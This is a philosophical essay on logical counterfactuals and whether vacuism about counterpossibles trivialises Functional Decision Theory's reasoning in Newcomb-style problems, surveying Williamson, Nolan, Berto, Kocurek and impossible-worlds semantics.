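# Impossible worlds and logical counterfactuals: is "if my algorithm output X" trivially true?

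## Why "if my algorithm output X" looks trivially true

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be the case if something were so, such as "if I had left earlier, I would have caught the train". A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent (the if-clause) could not be true. It is a logical counterfactual if the antecedent is a false claim of logic or mathematics, as in "if 7 were even, 14 would be divisible by 4". The best-known semantics for counterfactuals leads to vacuism, the view that every counterpossible is true, whatever its consequent (the then-clause). On that view, "if 7 were even, 14 would be prime" is also true.

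Logical counterfactuals seem to matter more in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, than in examples about the number 7, because one recent theory bases its advice on them. In *Functional Decision Theory*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that an agent should regard its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function. This function, the agent's decision algorithm δ, takes the agent's situation and returns an action. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells the agent to choose the output of δ that would lead to the best outcome. But δ has only one output for a given situation, and which one it has is a mathematical fact.

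### Newcomb's problem and the FDT equation

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only box B.

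Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent weighs what its act would cause. The act cannot change what is already in box B. If p is the agent's probability that box B is full, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So a CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that this reasoning leaves out a real dependence. Suppose two calculators both work out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet if one displays 7336 the other will too, because both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, meaning that if the function's output were different, both displays would be different. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not related in this way. A good predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision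 algorithm, so its prediction and the agent's decision depend on the same function, as the two displays do.

Their equation for FDT, the fourth in the paper, builds this in:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over actions a of E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. The agent takes the action a with the highest expected value E. The "do" operator, which comes from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable in the graph to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream and leaves the rest alone. In CDT's equation, the agent sets the variable for its physical act. In FDT's equation, it sets a variable for the output of its own algorithm, which it can do before it knows that output. The act and the prediction are both downstream of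 this variable, so they change together.

In Newcomb's problem the two values are then:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The FDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares give both figures correctly for their FDT agent, Fiona. For Eve, who follows the rival evidential decision theory and whose sum is the same, they print $999,000 for one box, a slip that changes no verdict.)

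The whole difference between $990,000 and $11,000 comes from the arrow in the graph that runs from the algorithm's output to the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked to derive that arrow using an operator called "true", which would take any logical sentence and return the agent's beliefs about how things would be if the sentence held. They do not know how to define this operator, so their equation takes the finished graph as input. They say nobody yet knows how to work out such a graph from observation and experiment, and call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

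### The charge in four steps

The arrow would presumably be correct if the conditional "if δ output two-boxing, the predictor would have predicted two-boxing" were true and its rivals were false. The usual account of when such a conditional is true goes back to Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973. It orders possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be, by closeness, meaning their relevant similarity to the actual world. A counterfactual is true if its consequent holds at all the closest worlds where its antecedent holds. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can be true even though there are possible worlds where I strike the match in a room without oxygen, because those worlds are further away.

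The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) states the rule with a selection function f. For a world w and a proposition A, f(w, A) is the set of A-worlds (worlds where A holds) most similar to w. "If A were so, C would be so" is true at w exactly when every world in f(w, A) is a C-world. If A is impossible, there are no A-worlds, so f(w, A) is the empty set. Every member of the empty set is trivially a C-world, so the conditional is true for any C, and for not-C too. Lewis did not assume that there is always a closest set of worlds, but his version has the same result for impossible antecedents.

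The charge against FDT follows quickly.

1. FDT evaluates conditionals of the form "if δ output a, then s would be the case".
2. δ is a fixed function, so for every action a that it does not output, the antecedent is impossible.
3. All counterpossibles are true.
4. So every untaken action would lead to every outcome, and comparing the actions tells the agent nothing.

Defenders of FDT state the first two steps themselves. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) describes the agent's beliefs as being about conditionals of the form in step 1, and one version of its formula weights each outcome by the probability of the matching conditional. For step 2, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a function that outputs "cooperate" on some input does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world.

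Soares and Levinstein's formula also shows how bad step 4 would be. Take an agent who accepts step 3 and is certain that δ outputs one-boxing. The antecedent for one-boxing is true, so its value stays at $990,000. For two-boxing, "box B would be full" and "box B would be empty" both have probability 1, so the weighted sum is $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $1,002,000, and two-boxing looks better. But if the agent is certain that δ outputs two-boxing, the same procedure gives $11,000 for two-boxing and $1,000,000 for one-boxing. Whichever action δ returns, the other looks better, for a reason unrelated to predictors or boxes.

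The graph version of FDT does not yield these absurd sums, since the "do" operator doesn't use possible worlds. But the same problem arises in choosing the graph. If all counterpossibles are true, then "if δ output two-boxing, the predictor would still have predicted one-boxing" is as true as the conditional that the arrow represents. We would then have no reason to prefer a graph with the arrow to one without it.

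One can also arrive at step 3 without any possible worlds. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which draws on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, starts from proofs by reductio. To show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction. Along the way she accepts "if there were a largest prime, C would be so" for every C that she can derive, even when C is absurd. From a mathematical falsehood, however, one can derive anything. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 3159. It is also 7336, so 7336 equals 3159. Subtract 3159 from both sides, and 4177 equals 0. Divide by 4177, and 1 equals 0. Multiply by a million, and a box with nothing in it holds $1,000,000. If supposing works like this, Schwarz concludes, FDT is "doomed". (He has a separate worry about what such a supposition does to the agent's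 probabilities.)

Schwarz sets aside the difference between what is mathematically true and what mathematicians can prove. This difference does not matter for a decision algorithm that halts, because a step-by-step record of δ's run proves what δ outputs. Supposing that δ outputs anything else therefore contradicts something provable.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning, and call this lack "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". Soares and Levinstein raise the worry that FDT requires considering what would happen if a particular function had a different output, and concede that "This worry is correct." They say that FDT needs a fuller theory of such conditionals to succeed, unless someone finds another way to specify it. Alexander Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*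 quotes the same concession from the 2020 *Journal of Philosophy* version of their paper. Soares and Levinstein maintain that it is clear which conditionals the agent should accept in the problems they discuss. They may well be right, but a vacuist will reply that the agent should accept all the other conditionals too.

### Uncertainty is not supposition

Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Their chief evidence is that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction.

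The twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, is still unproved. In September 2026 the statistician Weijie Su of OpenAI announced an AI-assisted proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 186 apart. The bound had stood at 246 from 2014 until a few days earlier, when other teams announced 240, 212 and then 188. Su said in an interview that a proof of the conjecture itself remained far off (韩 2026, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*). So mathematicians can still divide their confidence between the conjecture being true and being false, as they did in 2017, and work out what follows from each.

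That differs from supposing something one knows to be false. The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the primes are distributed, is a good test because Yudkowsky and Soares use it in the same paper, illustrating their undefined operator with the probability that it would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. In 2017 nobody knew whether either claim was true. Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* lists the problem as solved.

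A mathematician who has accepted the proof is now certain of the result. Before November, she could ask how likely C was given A, where A is the hypothesis being false. That probability is the probability of A and C together, divided by the probability of A. She now gives A a probability of zero, so the formula no longer gives an answer. She can still ask what the primes would be like if the hypothesis were false, but knowing how to reason under uncertainty doesn't help her answer.

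While she deliberates, the FDT agent does not know what δ will output, which gives the reply some plausibility. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona, having followed the argument for one-boxing, is almost certain that she one-boxes. They think she can still say that if she took both boxes, her algorithm would have had a different output and box B would probably be empty. They compare this with supposing that Fermat's last theorem, which has been proved, is false.

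Yudkowsky and Soares also cannot easily appeal to the agent's uncertainty about its own output, because they criticise evidential decision theory for depending on such uncertainty. That theory evaluates an act by conditional probability. If Eve is certain that she will take a $1 bill, taking a $100 bill has probability zero for her, so she cannot consider it. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a serious fault. FDT would share it if its logical counterfactuals were only conditional probabilities about an output the agent does not yet know. They mention a version of FDT like this in a footnote, but say that it lacks a definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences.

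The rest of their reply is stronger. They point out that an FDT agent need not evaluate every counterpossible, only those about how a prediction would change with her algorithm's output, and that people handle such questions fairly well. This is some evidence that people do not treat all counterpossibles as true. But under vacuism every counterpossible is true, including these, so people's skill helps FDT only if it gives a reason to reject step 3. Whether it does is a question about what such conditionals mean, so "technical" seems the wrong word for it.

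### Whatever algorithm I have

Perhaps FDT can do without the impossible supposition. Schwarz asks why the agent should not instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Some possible agents do choose A, so this supposition could be true. Those agents may not follow FDT, but he does not see why that would matter.

Kocurek traces the issue to an ambiguity in the words "my algorithm". The sentence "the number of planets could have been nine" is ambiguous in the same way. On the de dicto reading, it means that there could have been nine planets, which is true. On the de re reading, it means that eight, the actual number of planets, could have been nine, which is impossible. "If my algorithm output two-boxing" also has these two readings. Read de re, it is about δ, the function I actually run. Read de dicto, it is about whatever function I run in the world under consideration,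 which Kocurek writes as δ̂ ("delta hat"). In some possible worlds, I run a different function that returns two-boxing. So on the de dicto reading the antecedent is possible, and step 2 is false.

On the de dicto reading, FDT still seems to give the advice its defenders want in Newcomb's problem. In the closest worlds where the algorithm I have been running returns two-boxing, the predictor has studied that algorithm and left box B empty. Kocurek argues that the de dicto reading also preserves FDT's verdicts in two other well-known cases. One is Death in Damascus, where Death has written down in advance where he will meet the agent, and FDT advises the agent to stay put and save the cost of fleeing. Kocurek adds that the de dicto reading suits people better because most of them do not know which function describes their decision-making, and so have little use for suppositions about that particular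 function.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a move of this kind before either critic wrote. They describe a variant, FDT′, in which the agent asks, "what if I made my decisions using a different decision function?" She works out how well she would do if she ran each of a set of candidate functions, then imitates the best. Her actual function, d, carries out this search and is not among the candidates. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts the output of d. If the agent imagines running a candidate f while the predictor still predicts d, her imagined action is no longer linked to the prediction. To keep the link, she must imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like f. Yudkowsky and Soares say this requires her to know what would happen if d behaved differently than it does, which is the counterpossible she was trying to avoid.

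The argument is sound for some predictors and unsound for others. Suppose the predictor scans the agent and models whatever function she finds. In a world where the agent runs f, the predictor finds f and predicts f's output, and nobody has to imagine anything impossible. But suppose another system computes d for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves imagine two species that independently arrive at the same decision theory. Let a member of each play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that they use elsewhere. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player nothing. In the closest worlds where the player on Earth runs a different function, the player on the other planet still runs d and still does what d says. Defecting then pays $1,000 more whatever the other player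 does, so the de dicto reading gives the same advice as CDT. To recommend cooperation, FDT has to suppose that d itself returns something else. (For two robots from one factory there is a way round this, since one can suppose that the factory had installed f in both.)

Kocurek agrees that the de dicto reading does not dispose of the problem entirely. He identifies an assumption under which it returns, and calls it Counterfactual Robustness. His functions assign a score to each option, and the agent takes the option with the highest score. If "δ(x) = a" is short for "a scores highest in situation x", the assumption is:

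P( δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂(x) = a ) = P( δ̂ = δ ‖ δ(x) = a ) = 1

The double bar means "on the supposition that". In words, the agent is certain that she would still be running the very function she actually runs, even if her algorithm recommended a. Given this, the two readings collapse into one. Suppose that my algorithm, whichever it is, returns a. By the assumption, it is still δ. So δ returns a, and if a is an action that δ does not in fact return, that is impossible. (Kocurek needs a few modest extra principles, such as that one may exchange two names for the same thing within a supposition.)

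Kocurek thinks human agents seldom satisfy the assumption, though someone might after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. But a program may have access to its own source code, and FDT was developed with artificial agents in mind. He also notes that defenders of FDT often discuss what FDT itself would output, as if the agent already knew that FDT was her algorithm.

Access to source code is not enough to establish Counterfactual Robustness, however. A program that knows its code can still suppose that its programmers had written different code, just as I can suppose that my parents had chosen a different name for me. The assumption requires the agent to hold her algorithm fixed while supposing that its output is different, and Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares give no reason for doing so. The two species suggest one. If an agent knows that a distant system computes the same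 function as she does, for independent reasons, she learns nothing about that system by supposing that she ran a different function. She has to suppose that the shared function returned something else. That antecedent is impossible, so a defender of FDT must reject step 3 and agree with the non-vacuists that some counterpossibles are false.

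## Impossible-worlds semantics and the dispute with Williamson

Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, believed that he had squared the circle, meaning that he had constructed a square equal in area to a given circle with only a ruler and compasses. Nobody can do this. But suppose that he had done it in secret, and consider two claims about what would have followed:

- If Hobbes had squared the circle in secret, sick children then living in the mountains of South America would have cared.
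- If Hobbes had squared the circle in secret, sick children then living in the mountains of South America would not have cared.

The example goes back to Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*. He counted as true the claim that the children would not have cared, and as false the claim "if Hobbes had squared the circle, then everything would have been the case". *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) uses a pair like the one above. The children could not have known what Hobbes was doing and had worse troubles, so it seems false that they would have cared. On the standard semantics, both claims in the pair are true, because Hobbes squares the circle in no possible world. Anyone who trusts the impression that one of them is false must reject step 3 of the charge against FDT, that all counterpossibles are true.

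### Adding impossible worlds

Nolan keeps the standard rule but adds impossible worlds, which are ways things could not be and where impossible claims can be true. A counterfactual is still true if its consequent holds at all the closest worlds where its antecedent holds, but those worlds can now be possible or impossible. In the earlier notation, f(w, A), the set of closest A-worlds, therefore need not be empty when A is impossible.

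Some of the worlds where Hobbes squares the circle are just like ours apart from a hidden sheet of geometry. In others, children on another continent care about his result. The furthest world is the one Nolan calls the "explosion" world, where every proposition is true. No child cares in the closest worlds, so "would have cared" is false and "would not have cared" is true.

Most philosophers treat a possible world as a representation, such as a consistent set of sentences. Nolan points out that people who believe in consistent sets of sentences already believe in inconsistent ones, so they can accept impossible worlds without believing in a new kind of thing. Accepting impossible worlds would be extravagant for David Lewis, who thought that other worlds are as real as ours, because a real place where a contradiction held would make that contradiction true.

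Impossible worlds must not be closed under classical logic, meaning that a sentence can be true at such a world even though some of its logical consequences are not. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if these worlds were closed, any world containing a contradiction would be the explosion world, where every sentence is true. Nolan imagines an electron in a distant galaxy that both has and lacks a negative charge. It follows classically that all Australians vote for the Greens, but in the closest world with such an electron, Australian politics is much as it is now. FDT also needs worlds that are not closed, because a few lines of classical reasoning lead from a wrong sum to the conclusion that an empty box contains a million dollars. A world closed under those steps would be useless to an agent comparing boxes.

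Nolan argues that for any logical principle, even "A and B, therefore A", we can ask what would be so if it failed. Closing the impossible worlds under a weaker logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything, would still rule out some of these suppositions. Berto and colleagues therefore let their model assign a truth value to every sentence at an impossible world directly, so "A and B" can be true there while A is false. A counterpossible can then be false in a model with only two worlds, a possible one and an impossible one where A is true and B is false. If the impossible world is the closest A-world to the possible one, "if A were so, B would be so" is false at the possible world. Classical logic still holds, because an argument counts as valid if it preserves truth at the possible worlds.

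Nolan also suggests protecting ordinary counterfactuals with a condition he calls the Strangeness of Impossibility, which says that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world. His reason is that "the heavens will fall before (correct) logic fails us". When I say that I could not walk if I had no legs, I ignore worlds where I have legs despite having none, or where walking is a mathematical operation.

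He offers this as a conjecture, and there are cases against it. Kocurek's survey *Counterpossibles* describes one from the philosopher David Vander Laan. A student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. "If this program were to print 'Contradiction!', Peano arithmetic would be consistent" sounds false. But a fault could make the computer print the word, so the antecedent is possible. Under Nolan's condition, only possible worlds then count, and Peano arithmetic is consistent in all of them, so the conditional is true.

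This also shows why FDT puts the output of δ in the antecedent rather than the agent's bodily movement. It is possible for an agent whose algorithm returns one-boxing to grab both boxes because of a malfunction, and in the closest worlds where this happens, the predictor has still predicted one-boxing.

### Simplicity, logic and names

The philosopher Timothy Williamson gives the fullest defence of step 3 in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. He argues that vacuism follows from the standard semantics. Suppose that the truth of a counterfactual depends only on which possible worlds are antecedent-worlds and which of those are consequent-worlds. If the antecedent is impossible, both sets are empty, whatever the consequent, so all counterpossibles have the same truth value. "If A were so, A would be so" ought to be true even when A is impossible, so all counterpossibles are true.

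Vacuism also follows from the plausible principle that if A could not hold without B, then B would hold if A did. An impossible A cannot hold at all, so it cannot hold without B, whatever B is. Williamson uses this principle to explain how we know that something is necessary. On his account, we suppose it false and find that a contradiction would follow, which takes only our ordinary ability to think about counterfactuals.

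Berto and colleagues reply that a non-vacuist can keep much of this. Given the Strangeness of Impossibility, the link still holds whenever A is possible. They also introduce a sentence, ⊥, that is true at every impossible world and at no possible one. A is then necessary exactly when ⊥ would be true if A were false. This equivalence is correct but less useful than Williamson's. A person can discover that a supposition leads to a contradiction by working through it. To discover that it leads to ⊥, she must be able to tell that the worlds she is considering are impossible, which is what she wanted to find out. Berto and colleagues respond that Williamson's thinker must also know that contradictions cannot be true. But that one piece of knowledge serves in every case, so I side with Williamson on this point.

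Williamson also values the strength of the standard logic, which lets us reason freely within a supposition. If B and C would be true if A were, then anything that follows from B and C would be true too. When A is a contradiction, this rule makes every counterfactual with A as its antecedent true, because A would be true if A were, and everything follows from A. Berto and colleagues keep the rule for possible antecedents and drop it for impossible ones. Otherwise, they say, we would have to accept that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining. Williamson asks why speakers would have acquired a conditional that behaves so differently in the rare cases where its antecedent is impossible.

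The reply preserves everyday reasoning and keeps the same truth rule for all counterfactuals. But almost no inference is guaranteed under an impossible supposition, as Nolan accepts. He thinks it is still reasonable to go from "if I proved that π was rational, I would become rich" to "I would own more than five dollars' worth of property", because in the closest such worlds the impossibility affects only mathematics. That is a judgement about closeness, and an FDT agent would need to make many similar judgements, for example to go from "the predictor foresaw two-boxing" to "box B is empty".

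Another of Williamson's arguments concerns names. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, then it would have hit Phosphorus. But non-vacuists typically accept "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus" and reject "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus." Williamson objects that these counterfactuals are about the planet, so it should not matter which name we use.

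Berto and colleagues answer that the rocket could have stayed on course, so only possible worlds matter there, and in those the two names are interchangeable. Kocurek adds that a sentence can be sensitive to how we represent a thing without being about representations. This seems to answer the complaint about planets well. Williamson's example of "furze" and "gorse", two words for one shrub, is harder to answer. "If this were furze but not gorse, it would be furze but not gorse" is trivially true. Replacing the last word with "furze" gives "If this were furze but not gorse, it would be furze but not furze", which a non-vacuist will usually call false. So if swapping synonyms preserves truth, "furze" and "gorse" cannot be synonyms. The argument generalises to any pair of synonyms, and a semantics that allows any set of sentences to be a world seems committed to this conclusion.

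FDT has a related problem. Suppose the predictor knows the agent's algorithm by another name, g. If we cannot replace δ with g under the supposition that δ returned two-boxing, we cannot infer that g did too, and the prediction need not change. Kocurek favours a rule that allows the replacement whenever the two names would still refer to the same thing under the supposition. A defender of FDT would then have to show that δ and g would still be the same function if δ's output were different.

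### Are the intuitions mistaken?

Williamson's theoretical arguments must be weighed against the examples. Brogaard and Salerno (2013), in *Remarks on counterpossibles*, add one that involves an inference. A graduate student thinks that he would have refuted Fermat's last theorem if it had been false. His adviser tells him that this will still be false even if he finishes graduate school. But the theorem is necessarily true, so on the vacuist view the student's claim is true. The adviser can therefore deduce that the student will never finish. Brogaard and Salerno blame vacuism for this absurd result. A vacuist will instead reject the adviser's remark, because it denies a counterpossible. The example shows how natural such denials are, but it will not persuade someone who already thinks them mistaken.

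Brogaard and Salerno also object that vacuism makes counterpossibles uninformative. Williamson has the better argument here, because a counterpossible can be informative even if it would be true with any consequent. Someone who wonders whether Plato was Socrates can learn that he was not by hearing "if Plato had been identical with Socrates, 2 + 2 would have been 5".

Williamson proposes that some counterpossibles seem false because we judge conditionals by a fallible heuristic. We imagine the antecedent, ask whether the consequent holds, and give the conditional the same answer. So once we accept "if A were so, B would be so", we reject "if A were so, B would not be so". This works when A is possible, since the two conditionals cannot then both be true. In the Hobbes example, we quickly see that the children would not have cared, and so reject the claim that they would have. Williamson compares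 this with "every unicorn is hornless", which sounds false but is true in modern logic because there are no unicorns.

He cites 2005 psychological work by Evans, Handley and Over as evidence that people treat two conditionals with the same antecedent and contradictory consequents as inconsistent. This doesn't favour his semantics over its rival, because such pairs are inconsistent in ordinary cases on both views.

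Berto and colleagues offer two pairs of conditionals that do not fit the heuristic. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" seems true, and so does "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining". If the consequents are instead "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday", both conditionals seem false. Williamson can explain the rain pair, because he says we sometimes override our heuristics. Kocurek replies that this makes it hard to see what could count against Williamson's account. The Tuesday pair is more awkward for Williamson, since under the heuristic we reject one conditional only after accepting the other. He could say that we find no reason to accept either, but that is weaker than judging both false.

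Other vacuists, including Emery and Hill, compare counterpossibles to "if you lose, you lose", an empty truth that people use to convey something else. Kocurek points out that "I doubt that if you lose, you lose" sounds terrible, but it sounds fine to doubt that Hobbes would have ended world hunger if he had squared the circle.

Brogaard and Salerno rightly say that being able to explain an intuition away is not by itself a reason to do so. Williamson's reason is the simplicity of the standard theory. His heuristic makes the intuitions weaker evidence than they first seem, but it does not explain all of them, and I think they still favour non-vacuism.

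### Proof by contradiction

Williamson considers mathematical proofs strong evidence for vacuism. One example is the proof that there is no largest prime. Let p be a prime, and let p! be the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p. No prime up to p divides p! + 1, so if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime. But p! + 1 is larger than p, so if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would also be composite. It would then be both prime and composite, which is a contradiction, so p is not the largest prime. Mathematicians accept each of these conditionals. This practice led Schwarz to the general rule that would ruin FDT, that whatever we can derive from a supposition would be true if the supposition held.

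But the proof needs only a few counterpossibles to be true. It does not need "if there were a largest prime, sick children in South America would have cared", for example. Its last step infers "A is not so" from "if A were so, a contradiction would be so", which is valid in Berto and colleagues' semantics whether or not A is possible. So a non-vacuist can accept the proof and reject Schwarz's general rule.

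She still has to explain why the conditionals in the proof are true. Berto and colleagues appeal to context, which everyone agrees affects counterfactuals. We can say that Caesar would have used catapults if he had commanded in the Korean War, holding fixed the weapons he had, or that he would have used the atom bomb, holding fixed those of the 1950s. In a proof, they say, we hold fixed the ordinary facts about adding and multiplying. When we discuss finitism, which denies that there are infinitely many numbers, we might not hold fixed that every number has a successor. We could then correctly say that if there were a greatest number, there would be a greatest prime.

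The same issue arises over a smaller sum. Suppose I am asked for 5 + 7 and answer 11. It seems false that if 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got the sum right. Williamson replies that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after another eleven steps 0 would be 1. So if I gave 0 right answers, I also gave 1, and I would have got the sum right. Berto and colleagues object that this argument holds fixed facts about adding and subtracting that the supposition calls into question. To conclude that I would have got the sum wrong, we need only hold fixed the question, my answer and the fact that 11 is not 13.

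Williamson thinks an appeal to context is too easy, since one could use it against almost any argument. He also finds it hard to hear the conditionals about the largest prime as false, even once the contradiction is obvious and should change the context. Kocurek judges both sides' accounts incomplete. Vacuists have to explain how trivially true conditionals can be useful steps in a proof, where writers try to say exactly what they mean.

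Schwarz's argument does not refute FDT, because mathematical practice does not establish his general rule. But FDT needs a context in which δ's output can vary while enough arithmetic stays fixed for the agent to compare $1,000 with $1,000,000. The non-vacuist reply allows for such a context but does not describe it.

### Counterpossibles in science

Some philosophers argue that science needs false counterpossibles. Kocurek reports a 2019 example from Peter Tan. Diamond conducts electricity poorly because its atoms are covalently bonded, so Tan says it would have been a better conductor if they had not been. But diamond could not have been bonded in any other way. A vacuist might replace this antecedent with a possible one, such as that the same carbon atoms had formed graphite.

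Matthias Jenny's 2018 case, which Kocurek also describes, is closer to FDT because it concerns algorithms. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Nor can any algorithm determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid. But an algorithm given the answers to the halting problem could do so, and computability theorists therefore say that validity is decidable relative to the halting problem. Jenny takes this to mean that if the halting problem were algorithmically decidable, validity would be too. The antecedent is impossible, since which algorithms exist is not contingent. If vacuism were true, then on Jenny's reading every problem would be decidable relative to the halting problem, but some are not, such as determining which sentences of arithmetic are true.

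A vacuist can reply that textbooks define relative computability without counterfactuals. They describe a machine that can consult an "oracle" for answers to the halting problem, and define what such a machine can compute. Kocurek says the dispute is partly about which concept the theorists are investigating. Jenny's case is good evidence that experts can reason carefully from a false claim about algorithms. But the oracle definition specifies exactly what to change and what to keep, and FDT has no comparable definition for "δ returned something else".

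### Two kinds of impossible world

A supposition can be impossible without breaking any law of logic. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) gives the example "If gold had atomic number 50, gold would still be a metal." Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but we can still use classical logic while supposing otherwise. If no impossible world has to obey the laws of logic, we can no longer rely on classical logic in such cases.

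Huang and Wen therefore divide worlds into logic-normal worlds, which obey classical logic, and anti-logical worlds, which need not. Some logic-normal worlds are metaphysically impossible, such as those where gold has atomic number 50. In their version of the Strangeness of Impossibility, if an antecedent is logically possible, the worlds used to evaluate the conditional are all logic-normal. We can then use classical logic under the supposition, which partly answers Williamson's complaint about weak logic. An extension of their system requires every antecedent to have at least one world, so that no counterpossible is true merely because there are no worlds to check.

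Suppose that δ in fact returns one-boxing. Is a world where it returns two-boxing logic-normal or anti-logical? Huang and Wen's formal language contains no numerals or functions, so "δ returns two-boxing" would be a simple sentence. Logic alone does not rule it out, just as it does not rule out the claim about gold. It leads to a contradiction only when we add δ's program and the rules for running it.

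The answer therefore depends on what else the world keeps. If it keeps the program and all the rules alongside the different output, its sentences are jointly inconsistent and it is anti-logical. The agent then has no guarantee that anything follows from anything. A logic-normal world with the different output must drop the program or at least one rule. If it drops the program, "δ" stands there for a different function, which is close to the de dicto reading, about whatever algorithm the agent has. If it keeps the program but changes a step in the calculation, other calculations that use the same step may also come out differently, including the predictor's and the agent's own. Classical logic does not determine which of these worlds is closest.

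## What a decision theory needs beyond non-trivial truth

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) use the example of two programs that play a prisoner's dilemma, each knowing that the other is identical. If both cooperate, each gets 2 units of utility. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because defecting gets her 1 more than cooperating would, whatever the copy does.

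Suppose that both programs run δ and that δ in fact returns "cooperate", so each player gets 2. To check that this is the better choice, an FDT agent must know what she would get if δ returned "defect". Here are three of the impossible worlds where it does:

- Both players defect, and I get 1.
- I defect, the copy cooperates, and I get 3.
- Both players defect, but the payoffs are arbitrary, and I get 10.

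On the vacuist view, "if δ returned 'defect', I would get 1" is true, and so is "if δ returned 'defect', I would get 3". Once we admit impossible worlds, one of these can be true and the other false, so neither is trivial. But whether each is true depends on which world is closest. If both players defect in that world, defecting gives the agent 1 and she should cooperate. If only she defects, defecting gives her 3 and she should defect, as she would under CDT. If the payoffs in that world are arbitrary, she should defect in the hope of 10.

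FDT needs the first of these answers, but the truth rule is compatible with all three. It also isn't obvious that the world where both defect is the most similar to ours. Since δ returns "cooperate", the copy actually cooperates. It still does so in the world with a lone defector, so that world differs from ours in one player's action rather than two.

### Background facts and a priori connections

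Brogaard and Salerno offer an explicit rule for ordering impossible worlds. Of two such worlds, w1 is closer than w2 if and only if it meets these conditions:

- (a) w1 has no more sentences than w2 that formally contradict the relevant background facts, which the context fixes.
- (b) If they have equally many, w1 preserves more "a priori*" implications than w2.

For a given speaker and context, one sentence a priori* implies another if the second is a relevant consequence of the first that the speaker can know without investigating the world. The star indicates that, unlike in common usage, logical truths do not automatically count as a priori*.

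Condition (b) is needed because counting falsehoods is not enough. If water had not been H2O, it still would not have been a monkey. But a world where water is some other chemical and a world where water is a monkey may contain equally many falsehoods. Condition (b) puts the monkey world further away because speakers know a priori that water is not a monkey.

Suppose the background facts are that both players run δ, that each does what δ returns, and that the payoffs are as stated. Since impossible worlds need not be closed under logic, the world with a lone defector can include all these facts, together with "δ returns 'defect'" and "the copy cooperates", without formally contradicting any one of them. Condition (a) then ties this world with the one where both players defect, and condition (b) breaks the tie in favour of the latter, because it preserves the implication from what δ returns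 to what the copy does. FDT also needs the world with arbitrary payoffs to lose, and it does, either in the same way or under (a) if it contains the negation of the payoff rule.

But suppose we add "the copy cooperates" to the background. This is true, and an agent who knows what δ returns can work it out. The world where both defect now contradicts a background fact, while the world where only the agent defects does not. Condition (a) therefore selects the second world without any need for condition (b), and the agent should defect.

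Brogaard and Salerno expect context to determine which facts to hold fixed, as it determines which weapons Caesar would have used in a modern war. But CDT and FDT disagree precisely about whether to hold the copy's action fixed, so a defender of FDT needs some further reason not to.

The rule also makes closeness depend on what the speaker knows. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise her own algorithm when an opponent's code is obfuscated or written in a foreign programming language. An agent who fails to recognise it has no a priori* connection between "δ returns 'defect'" and "the other player defects". That may be a good account of what she can reasonably conclude, but it is a strange account of what would happen, since the opponent runs δ whether she notices or not.

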